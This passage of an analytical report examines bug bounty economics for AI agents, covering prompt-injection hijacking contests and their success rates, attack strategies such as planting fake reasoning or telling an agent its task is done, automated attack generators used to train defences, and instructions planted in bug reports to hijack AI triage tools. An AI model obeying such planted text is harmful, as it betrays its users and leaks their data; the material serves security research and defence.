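Most of these ratios are probably too high, because Rescorla's $p_r$ covers the whole life of a flaw and three of the four rates cover a shorter period.

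RAND's rates are lower even over a longer period. After three months, 0.87% of RAND's flaws had a second finder, compared with 6.9% of Chrome's and 13.9% of Android's one month after the first report. The two studies probably sampled different kinds of flaws. Researchers who report flaws often use similar tools and look in similar places, while a group that builds private exploits may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. If so, a flaw that reaches a bounty program is more likely than one of RAND's to have a second finder.

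But the second person to find a flaw may be another honest researcher. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, explains that a report's value depends on the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. If a company pays for a flaw a week before another researcher would have reported it, it gains one week of protection. None of the three rediscovery studies measured how often the next finder was an attacker.

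### What one fix is worth when other flaws remain

Suppose a product has $n$ equivalent flaws, any one of which would let an attacker steal the same data. Attackers have a chance $p_r$ of finding each flaw within a year, and a theft costs $L$. Fixing one flaw prevents a theft only if attackers would have found that flaw and none of the others, so the fix saves an average of

$$L\,p_r\,(1-p_r)^{n-1}$$

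Fixing all of them at once saves $L\,[1-(1-p_r)^n]$. The next table uses the $10 million loss from the earlier Copilot example and two of the measured rates, and again treats every rediscoverer as an attacker.

| Equivalent flaws | Fix one, $p_r$ = 5.7% | Fix one, $p_r$ = 12.7% | Fix all, $p_r$ = 5.7% | Fix all, $p_r$ = 12.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $570,000 | $1.27 million | $570,000 | $1.27 million |
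| 10 | $336,000 | $374,000 | $4.4 million | $7.4 million |
| 100 | $1,700 | $2 | Almost $10 million | Almost $10 million |

A higher chance of rediscovery makes fixing a flaw more valuable when it is the only one, but almost worthless when there are 100, because attackers will nearly always find one of the other 99. A buyer therefore can't use rediscovery data to judge what a bounty is worth without some idea of how many other flaws an attacker could use instead.

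A hundred payments of $1,700 would total $170,000, far less than the $10 million that removing all 100 flaws would save. The first fixes achieve very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few flaws. A company that expects to stop halfway might do better to spend the money on something else.

In the model, a second theft adds nothing to the loss. If each flaw exposed different customers, the losses would add up, and every fix would be worth $L\,p_r$ however many flaws remained. The model also leaves out the attacker's costs. Even when 99 substitutes exist, a fix may stop a thief who knows only the fixed flaw and can't afford to look for another.

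### Framework and product flaws

Framework flaws most closely resemble the flaws in the older studies. After LangChain's maintainers fixed LangGrinch by adding the missing check, attackers could not get the same result from an updated copy by rewording the planted text.

Rescorla's objection is strongest here, because users install framework fixes themselves and attackers may strike within a day, as they did with Langflow in March. The median time to install a fix is about 20 days, so if users update at a steady rate, the average copy stays exposed for about 29 days. At the 12.7% rediscovery rate, a report reduces harm only if secret attacks of the same intensity would have lasted at least about 200 days. They quite possibly would have, since the LangGrinch error was in the code for two and a half years. But fewer attackers usually exploit a flaw while it is secret than after it is public.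 If the secret attacks did a tenth as much harm per day, they would have to last at least about five and a half years.

The objection largely does not apply to an agent that runs on its maker's own servers. Microsoft, for example, can fix Copilot for every customer before it tells anyone about the flaw, so $C_{pub}$ is close to zero and almost any chance of rediscovery is enough to justify reporting the flaw.

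But similar coding errors can occur in several places. Ozment suggested that after someone publishes a new kind of flaw, others look for the same mistake elsewhere. In one three-month period of 2004, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. Among agent frameworks, LangChain had paired flaws in its Python and JavaScript versions, and Langflow's March flaw returned. Fixing only the reported flaw may leave several equivalent ones in place.

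Product flaws lie somewhere in between. An agent has a limited number of routes for sending data out, and closing one stops every planted text that depends on it. But Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak when the same team found the three ReLeak routes. Some of these may have arrived with new features, in which case new routes were appearing as Microsoft closed old ones. A general rule that blocks an agent from sending private data anywhere after it has read a stranger's text would help more than closing another route, although it would also prevent some useful work.

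### Whether model flaws run out

The best evidence on model flaws comes from Gray Swan's first hijacking contest, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped analyse. Dziemian and colleagues staged 18 scenarios where agents used tools such as email or home devices, 15 where they wrote code, and eight where they operated a computer through its screen. The 464 contestants saw the models under random false names, so a model's reputation could not influence them. They could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

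Hijacking attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents operating a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Success rates varied more between models than between these types of agent. Contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, and 1.0% and 1.3% of the time against the other two Claude models. Models with similar scores on a difficult science test could differ widely in how often they were hijacked, so more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

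Successes rose steadily throughout the contest, with no sign that the supply of flaws was running down, as in Rescorla's result. This could mean that a model has countless weaknesses, or that it has a few that people exploited repeatedly. Nobody was fixing the models during the contest, so a successful attack could keep working. The organisers removed exact copies, but a contestant who changed a few words could count the same trick again.

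Dziemian and colleagues found groups of successful attacks that were nearly identical in wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one person from one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Success against some models also rose sharply around the time contestants discovered templates that worked widely. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few people's habits had a large effect on the results.

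The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies, and none was dominant. The most successful, which planted fake reasoning for the model to continue, worked 4.3% of the time, and many others worked between 3% and 4%. Training a model to resist the top strategy would leave attackers with plenty of others that work nearly as well. The average attempt combined four strategies, which makes it even harder to separate one weakness from another.

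After the contest, the team reran about 2,700 of the successful attacks against every model, including newer ones added for comparison. The success rates are much higher than in the contest because each attack had already worked on at least one model.

| Model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate of reused attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
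| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 16% |

Attacks that worked on Opus also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. There were only 44 Opus attacks, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that strong models have learned to resist simpler attacks, and that the attacks that still work on them exploit a weakness most models share.

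The results for the two Gemini models give some hope that attackers could run out of flaws. About a third as many of the old attacks worked on the newer model as on the older one, so a new model can remove many working attacks at once. This doesn't show that the newer model has fewer weaknesses, because attackers would adapt their texts to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds of the contest up to August 2026, but later rounds can't easily show whether flaws are running out, because Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for each one. A lower success rate in a later round could mean that the models had improved or that the scenarios were harder.

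The contest also judged each submission only once, so some of the successes were lucky. In the reruns, some attacks failed against the same model they had first beaten.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Developers train their models on successful attacks, so a second way to judge a collection of attacks is by how well it protects a model against attacks that were not in its training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared collections from two automatic attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool is an AI model that earns a reward whenever its planted text hijacks the target, a little like a researcher paid for each working example.

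A model trained on a larger collection of attacks can be more vulnerable to new ones. Against a small model called Qwen3-4B, the attack tool PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack. The most successful of the three worked on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

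The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
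| Llama-8B, imitation of correct actions | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first gap is large, and even that has a p-value of about 0.06 on a simple comparison of proportions. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security) that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen model on them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more attacks make a defence worse, but better evidence that the number of attacks is a poor guide to how well the resulting defence protects.

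He and his colleagues think the reason is repetition. When a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that it had finished the user's task, it tended to reuse the trick with new wording. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these checked the text rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's makers had reported that their tool could pass such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

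To test this explanation, the team had an AI model describe how each attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. The team then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained attacks from a separate collection. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped improving early in its run, even as it gathered thousands more attacks. The scores depend on an AI model's judgement of what counts as the same technique, but they are consistent with the contest, where one person had produced 63 versions of a single template.

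The team's own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques. If $E$ is the score for how fully the known techniques explain an attack, the extra reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-E & \text{if the attack works} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

PIPETTE regularly adds new techniques to its list and keeps the old ones, so the attacking model can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier trick. Its score reached about 0.6 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Persistent attackers succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE on at most four of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also uses a different method to train the defending agent, so the wider range of attacks may explain only part of these results.

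### What a buyer should pay for

Paying for each working text gives researchers the same incentive that the attack tools had. Suppose a company has $40,000 to spend and receives 100 working texts based on four techniques. One researcher sends 60 versions of one technique, and another sends a single text that uses a different technique.

| Payment rule | Researcher with 60 versions | Researcher with one new technique |
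|---|---|---|
| $400 for each working text | $24,000 | $400 |
| Ten times as much for the first text of each technique | $20,300 | $2,900 |
| $10,000 for each technique, nothing for further versions | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The middle rule follows a suggestion in *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, that new classes of attack should earn five to ten times as much as known patterns. Even at ten times as much, rewording an attack pays better than discovering a new one in this example, because another version takes so little work. A company that wants new techniques has to limit the number of versions it pays for as well as raise the reward for the first.

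The blog's reason for paying something for known patterns is that researchers might otherwise stop reporting them. A company could address this concern by paying for a new version only when it defeats a fix meant to stop the technique. The company would learn something new from such a report, but usually not from the sixtieth version of an attack it hasn't fixed.

PIPETTE's score could help triage staff decide which techniques are new, but researchers would soon learn to write texts that the scoring model rates as unfamiliar. A more practical test is whether the attack still works after the company trains its model on the techniques it already knows. Training takes time, so the company could pay part of the reward when it confirms the attack and the rest if the attack survives. Researchers dislike waiting for money, so the first payment would have to be large enough to justify their work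 by itself.

A technique that works in 21 scenarios is also worth more than one that works in a single staged mailbox, and the transfer results suggest paying extra for attacks that beat the most resistant models. The 44 attacks on Opus would have been a useful warning to every other developer in the contest, which strengthens the case for sharing the cost.

For product and framework flaws, the buyer should pay for the fault in the design or code, however many texts can exploit it. If a researcher finds a new way for data to leave Copilot, Microsoft can close it, and one working text is enough to prove the flaw exists. If a researcher shows that the same coding mistake occurs in five connectors, the reward should reflect the number of places that need a fix. Otherwise the researcher may earn more by reporting the five errors separately, and the maintainers may patch the first without looking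 for the rest.

Collecting many working attacks is still useful for measuring how often an agent fails, but a company also needs the failed attempts, and a contest supplies both.

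## How AI-assisted bug hunting changes the market

AI has made it easier to search software for flaws, which helps both researchers and attackers. It has also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone still has to check each report. In 2026 several bounty programs cut their rewards or stopped taking reports, while AI tools were finding real flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

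### What it costs to find and exploit a flaw

AI models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla found no type of flaw that people can find but the model can't.

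Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out what each fix repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, could turn these fixes into attacks. Using only what was public when each version came out, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

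The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 in all, or about $17,000 per version, including the work of building a realistic test environment. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack.

Every attack also started from a fix that Mozilla had published, so the $1,000 is not the price of finding a flaw from scratch. The attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on October 27, so the next attack should be harder. If it were no harder, an attacker could keep up with Firefox's weekly updates for about $52,000 a year.

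Other figures support this, though most come from companies that sell AI models. Early in 2026, Anthropic found that finding Firefox flaws with its model Claude cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them, and the exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. In a later study covered by The Decoder, Anthropic concluded that one person could turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks they could solve reliably. The Decoder reports that each task cost about $15 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

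The makers of open-weight models can't monitor or cut off the people who use them. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that these models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability. Restrictions on the leading commercial models may therefore hold attackers back for only about half a year.

Agent frameworks are probably easier targets than Firefox. Their code is also public, most have far less protection than a browser, and attackers can exploit flaws long before most users install a fix, as they did with Langflow in March.

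Even if cheaper search helps researchers and attackers equally, it makes a fix less likely to come before an attack. The table applies the earlier formula for this probability.

| Researchers' finds per year | Attackers' finds per year | Time to fix | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 39% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 months | 58% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 months | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 month | 39% |
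| 3 | 3 | 6 months | 11% |

When researchers and attackers both search three times as fast, researchers still find the flaw first in half of cases. But attackers are much more likely to find it while the maker is working on the fix, so the maker has to fix flaws three times as fast to keep the old odds.

### Why researchers may not keep the savings

In the earlier example, a 200-hour search cost $15,000 and the break-even reward was about $102,000. If AI tools cut the cost of that search to $6,000, including model usage, and nothing else changes, the break-even reward drops to about $41,000 and many more programs become worth a researcher's time.

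Other researchers have the same tools, though. If the chance of a duplicate rises from 30% to 72%, the break-even reward returns to $102,000. The saving disappears once the chance of being first falls by the same proportion as the cost, which here is 60%.

Something similar happened without AI in the spring of 2020, when newcomers crowded into Bugcrowd and the chance that a valid report earned money fell by more than half. A drop that large would cancel a cost saving of about 55%. AI could produce even more overlap between reports, because newcomers bring different habits but people who run the same model on the same code may get much the same list of bugs. A researcher who has a better tool, or who looks where the models do badly, would keep more of the saving.

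Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, already shows signs of overlap. Its partners use the Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger on September 8 and more than 1,650 on November 2, according to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else will find and fix them first.

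VulnCheck also notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some of these duplicates may be older than they look. VulnCheck puts the duplicate rate at 4.4% of all Anthropic's findings, but most of those findings are still secret, so outsiders could not have matched them to other reports. The rate is about 23% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. That is nearly twice the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues measured in 2017, although the two counts cover different software and use different definitions.

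Overlap of this kind is also what the half-day argument about brokers' prices depends on.

### The cost of checking reports

AI-written reports impose what Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls an asymmetric cost. Asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes a minute, but answering the resulting report is slow and expensive. At curl, the data transfer tool, assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several members of the seven-person security team, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

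Let $T$ be the cost of checking one report, $v$ the share of reports that are valid, and $R$ the average reward. A program then pays

$$\text{Cost per valid flaw} = \frac{T}{v} + R$$

The next table assumes four hours of checking per report at $75 an hour, so $T$ is $300, and a reward of $2,000.

| Valid share | Reports checked per valid flaw | Checking cost | Total cost per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
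| 20% | 5 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 10% | 10 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 2% | 50 | $15,000 | $17,000 |

When the share of reports that are valid falls from 20% to 2%, the checking cost per valid flaw rises tenfold, and the total cost per valid flaw, including the reward, rises almost fivefold. The reward's share of that total falls from more than half to about an eighth. At 2%, halving the time it takes to check a report would save $7,500 per valid flaw, while abolishing the reward would save only $2,000, unless it also discouraged people from sending false reports.

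Many programs can't buy more checking time at any price, because only a few people know the code well enough. A team with 200 hours a month can check 50 reports at four hours each. If it receives 50 reports and 20% are valid, it finds ten real flaws. If false reports then raise the total to 500, only 2% are valid, and the team can expect to find one of the ten flaws that month. The other nine stay in the queue, which gives attackers more time to find them independently.

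The sender's expected profit explains where the false reports come from. A report with a 2% chance of earning $2,000 is worth $40 on average to its sender. Few people would spend two hours writing a report for that amount. But if a model writes each one for $1, a hundred reports cost the sender $100 and earn $4,000 on average, while checking them costs the program $30,000.

### How bounty programs responded

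| Program | What changed in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended payments in January; moved minor flaws to a public tracker on October 26 | Too many worthless reports; later, too many reports of every kind |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions | AI finds flaws faster than open-source projects can repair them |
| Google Chrome | Cut the base reward for memory errors to $500 | Proof now matters more than a long write-up |
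| Google Android | Raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million | Focus on flaws with the most impact and those AI finds hard |
| GitHub | Cut public rewards by at least half on July 27; created a better-paid program for proven researchers | Less noise, more attention to good work |
| Google open source | Stopped taking product flaws on October 1 | Automated reports, mostly invalid |

curl's experience is the most instructive because its maintainers publish so much about it. In 2025 curl received three or four reports a week, and only a small fraction were valid. The maintainers tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports nobody admitted to it. They tried bans, which people evaded with new accounts. In January 2026 they stopped paying.

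The curl project received about ten new reports a day during one bad week in October (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). By then, many reports described real flaws. Two weeks earlier, Stenberg had counted 24 confirmed flaws in a single release cycle, a record for curl, although the cycle was two weeks shorter than normal (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 9, 2026*).

A program that had stopped paying received many times as many reports as it had when it paid. No plausible price elasticity could explain that increase. Searching for bugs became so much easier that credit, practice or publicity was enough to make people report. Ending payments may still have deterred some of the people who sent junk for money, but the maintainers' total workload went up.

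In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that curl now wants low and medium severity flaws reported as public issues, and keeps only high and critical reports private. More people can then help to assess and fix the minor flaws. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, so this removes most of the private work. The change is risky because attackers can read the public reports too, and they sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Ament and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. But a team that is "brought to the brink", as Stenberg puts it, may have no better option.

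The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund paid for by several large software companies, rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Of this, 80% went to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the fund, thinks that split needs to change now that flaws are easier to find.

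Other projects lost their bounties as a result. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had relied on the fund since 2016, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The pause is bad news even for agent frameworks that never used the fund, because it halts one of the best-known examples of companies pooling money for shared software.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut rewards for some Chrome flaws to a tenth of their previous level but still offered up to $250,000 for a complete chain of Chrome exploits. Google's own tools can now explain a flaw and suggest a fix, so it wants short reports that demonstrate the flaw is real. Its $1.5 million Android reward is for a zero-click attack on the Pixel phone's security chip that survives a restart. Despite the cuts, Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than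 in 2025.

This makes sense if a company can run the same models as everyone else. Paying $5,000 for a flaw that Google could find with $50 of computing wastes money and attracts many people who report the same flaw. The reward should go to flaws that Google's own search would miss. OpenAI, by contrast, raised its security rewards in November.

GitHub's public program now pays $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while its invited program pays $20,000 and at least $30,000 for the same severities, according to GitHub (2026). Before the change, the public program paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports. A researcher qualifies for the invited program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

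With the odds and hourly rate from the earlier example, the new public reward for a high-severity flaw pays for just under ten hours of searching, and the reward for invited researchers pays for 39. An outsider would have to treat the public program partly as a way to earn an invitation. That may suit someone who plans to stay with GitHub for years, but not someone who moves between programs.

Google has frozen its open-source bug bounty, which had paid from $100 to $31,337 for flaws in software that Google gives away. Google said that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, meaning ways to tamper with the software before it reaches users. This exception is useful because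 both attacks on LiteLLM were of that type.

It is unclear whether the pause affects Google's own agent framework, the Agent Development Kit. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its cloud or AI products to those products' programs. An agent framework seems a good candidate, but neither Markovic nor Poireault mentions the kit. Markovic writes only that the cloud program may accept flaws in some cloud-related projects, so a researcher can't be confident of a reward without asking Google first.

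### Real flaws that nobody has fixed

Even without false reports, there would be a backlog of real flaws to fix. The most widely quoted measure of this backlog is VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's ledger. On November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September 8, it had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures make the situation look worse than it is. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and 629 known patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. The larger number includes every flaw patched after it was reported, whether or not the maintainer answered.

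| Measure | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as fixed, among all findings | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Patched, among flaws reported to maintainers | 629 | 5,087 | 12.4% |

The second measure is fairer to maintainers, who can't fix a flaw that Anthropic hasn't told them about. But it includes many flaws they have had little time to fix, because Anthropic had reported fewer than half as many by early September, judging by the ledger figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even so, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch. At the average pace since April of about 90 patches a month, fixing them would take roughly four years.

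VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ends its post with an advertisement, as KIberblick points out, so it has a reason to be dramatic. It is right that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. It is less convincing when it treats the small number of exploited flaws, two of the 442 with CVE numbers that it traces to Anthropic, as a sign that the findings don't matter, because finding a flaw is useful if maintainers fix it before attackers use it.

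Anthropic has too few people to check these flaws, which delays reporting them to maintainers. By October its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had checked about 6,000. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, according to KIberblick. However, Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as confirmed, and the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the total.

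On October 8, Anthropic opened a scanning service that open-source projects can join for free. Projects can choose to receive reports before anyone has checked them, which leaves the checking to their maintainers. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports from the service at curl. The maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Of the 25 assessed reports, 24% were valid, so at $300 a check, each confirmed flaw cost the maintainers about $1,250. curl has been searched unusually thoroughly, and other projects may benefit more from the service.

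Maintainers appear much more likely to fix flaws that have been verified before they are reported. KIberblick runs a small AI search and verifies each finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick published these figures about its own tool, and its staff could choose responsive projects, so the gap between 80% and 12.4% probably overstates the benefit of verification.

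Mozilla argues that cheap discovery favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to be able to spend months finding one flaw that defenders had missed, but they lose that advantage if defenders can find every flaw cheaply. The argument holds for Mozilla, which has the staff to fix what it finds and can update Firefox automatically. It is much weaker for a volunteer who maintains an agent's connector in the evenings, because the connector's flaws become just as cheap to find but the volunteer has no more time to fix them.

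Some programs have started to pay for repairs. Google offers higher Android rewards for reports that include a patch, and it has directed open-source researchers to a separate program that pays for security improvements. But someone has to review the patches, and a patch helps only if checking it takes less time than writing it would have. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time because so many AI-assisted ones had arrived, often with long explanations that Stenberg suspects the contributors did not understand.

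### Ways to control the flow, and whom they shut out

The most direct way to discourage junk reports is to require a deposit that the sender loses if the report is invalid. In the example above, a junk report was worth $40 to its sender, so a $40 deposit would make junk unprofitable. It would barely deter someone with an even chance of being right, who would expect to earn $1,000 and lose $20. Cantina already takes deposits. They work badly for agent hijacks, because a genuine attack can fail a fair check, and an honest researcher would then lose the money. They also keep out people who can't easily pay from their country and people who found a flaw by chance and only want to help. A disclosure program that offers no reward could hardly ask for a deposit.

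Reputation gates limit people who have no record of good reports. GitHub lets newcomers on HackerOne submit up to four reports while they establish themselves. Someone whose reports are valid 2% of the time has a 92% chance of getting all four wrong, compared with 6% for someone who is right half the time. But a determined spammer can open another account, and a capable beginner who is right one time in five would fail all four 41% of the time. People with new skills, such as the Melbourne lawyer who excelled in Gray Swan's arena, are the most likely to be in that beginner's position.

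Requiring a working demonstration shifts the burden of checking back to the sender. GitHub asks for one, and under Google's new Chrome rules it should make up most of the report. This is reasonable for a framework flaw like LangGrinch, because the triage team can run the demonstration. The requirement is hard on people who can recognise a flaw but can't exploit it. It also excludes some flaws that nobody can demonstrate without a real attack, such as the leaked keys that GitGuardian reported. The demonstration has to show an actual flaw, because AI tools can produce code that runs perfectly but proves only that the software does what its makers intended.

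The platforms are also using AI to check reports. HackerOne has added AI agents that validate findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and HackerOne's chief executive warned against dismissing AI-assisted reports outright, saying their quality had risen. Even an imperfect filter could save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 20 of them valid, and the filter passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the rest. People then check 116 reports and find 18 real flaws. The cost of checking reports, per valid flaw found, falls from $15,000 to about $1,900, excluding rewards and the cost of running the filter.

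The two flaws that the filter loses are more likely to be new kinds of hijack than familiar coding errors. An AI model trained on past reports will recognise the familiar errors more easily, and a new kind of hijack may look like an agent doing what its user asked. Researchers with the most original findings are therefore the most likely to have them rejected, and a program needs some way for them to appeal to a person.

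An AI triage tool is also an agent that reads text from strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions in a bug report. If the tool can see other researchers' unpublished reports and send messages, the attacker could try to make it reveal unfixed flaws. A company can limit the damage by letting the tool read and score only one report at a time, and leaving payments, replies and rejections to staff.

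## Whether present rewards buy enough effort

A reward can be compared with what the search costs the researcher, what another buyer would pay, or the harm that a fix prevents. Arguments about bounties often mix up these standards, though a reward can be generous by one and much too small by another.

### Three yardsticks

| Compare the reward with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The researcher's break-even reward | Whether someone who works for money would start searching |
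| A rival buyer's offer | Whether a finder who is willing to sell would report the flaw instead |
| The harm that the fix prevents | Whether the search is worth paying for at all |

The break-even reward matters when a researcher is deciding whether to search for a flaw. Once they have found one, the only work left is writing it up, so a $4,000 reward can be plenty to get a known flaw reported even if it is far too little to make anyone look for it.

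A rival's offer matters only for finders who would accept it. Suppose 100 people each find a flaw, and 95 of them would never sell. A company that raises its reward from $20,000 to $412,000, the amount needed to match the broker in the earlier example, pays the higher reward to all 100. The increase costs about $39 million, or nearly $8 million for each of the five flaws it keeps off the market. It makes sense only if each sale would do more harm than that.

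The harm prevented sets an upper limit on what to pay. The company pays only a share $q$ of the advertised reward on average, so the average payment that covers a researcher's costs is lower than the break-even reward. If $S$ is the expected harm that a fix prevents, and the other letters mean the same as in the break-even formula, a reward $R$ is too low when

$$qR < \frac{ch}{p(1-d)} < S$$

If $S$ is smaller than the middle term, the reward may still fail to attract researchers, but the company is right not to raise it. Strictly, the middle term should also include the cost of checking reports.

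### Four rewards and the cost of a search

The next table applies the break-even formula to two invented searches. The first is the earlier example of 200 hours of skilled work, which costs $15,000 and breaks even at a reward of about $102,000. The second uses AI tools and costs $2,000, but 60% of its valid finds are duplicates. With the other terms unchanged, it breaks even at a reward of about $24,000.

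| Reward | Expected income from a $15,000 skilled search | Expected income from a $2,000 AI-assisted search |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (LangChain, for LangGrinch) | $588 | $336 |
| $7,500 (OpenAI's safety program, maximum) | $1,103 | $630 |
| $20,000 (Google's AI program, maximum before bonuses) | $2,940 | $1,680 |
| $100,000 (OpenAI, exceptional critical flaws) | $14,700 | $8,400 |

None of the rewards covers the cost of the skilled search. OpenAI's $100,000 reward falls $300 short, and it is the only one that covers the AI-assisted search. LangChain has promised no reward since July 2026, so its row in the table is now too favourable.

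The $100,000 row is too favourable for a different reason. The calculation gives both searches a 30% chance of finding a qualifying flaw, but a flaw that OpenAI considers exceptional must be much rarer than one that Google would accept as a hijack. If the chance is 5%, the break-even reward is about $612,000 for the skilled search and $143,000 for the AI-assisted one. The $172,000 maximum with bonuses, which Pogorelec reported in November, would then cover the AI-assisted search but not the skilled one.

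The other guesses matter too. This table changes them one at a time, then combines the changes that favour the company.

| Assumption | Break-even reward | Rewards that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled search** | $102,000 | None |
| An hour is worth $25 instead of $75 | $34,000 | $100,000 |
| The chance of a find is 60% | $51,000 | $100,000 |
| No duplicates, and full payment | $50,000 | $100,000 |
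| All three changes | $8,300 | $20,000 and $100,000 |
| **AI-assisted search** | $24,000 | $100,000 |
| The search costs $500 | $6,000 | $7,500 and above |
| The chance of a find is 60% | $11,900 | $20,000 and $100,000 |
| The chance of a find is 10% | $71,400 | $100,000 |
| 90% of finds are duplicates | $95,200 | $100,000 |

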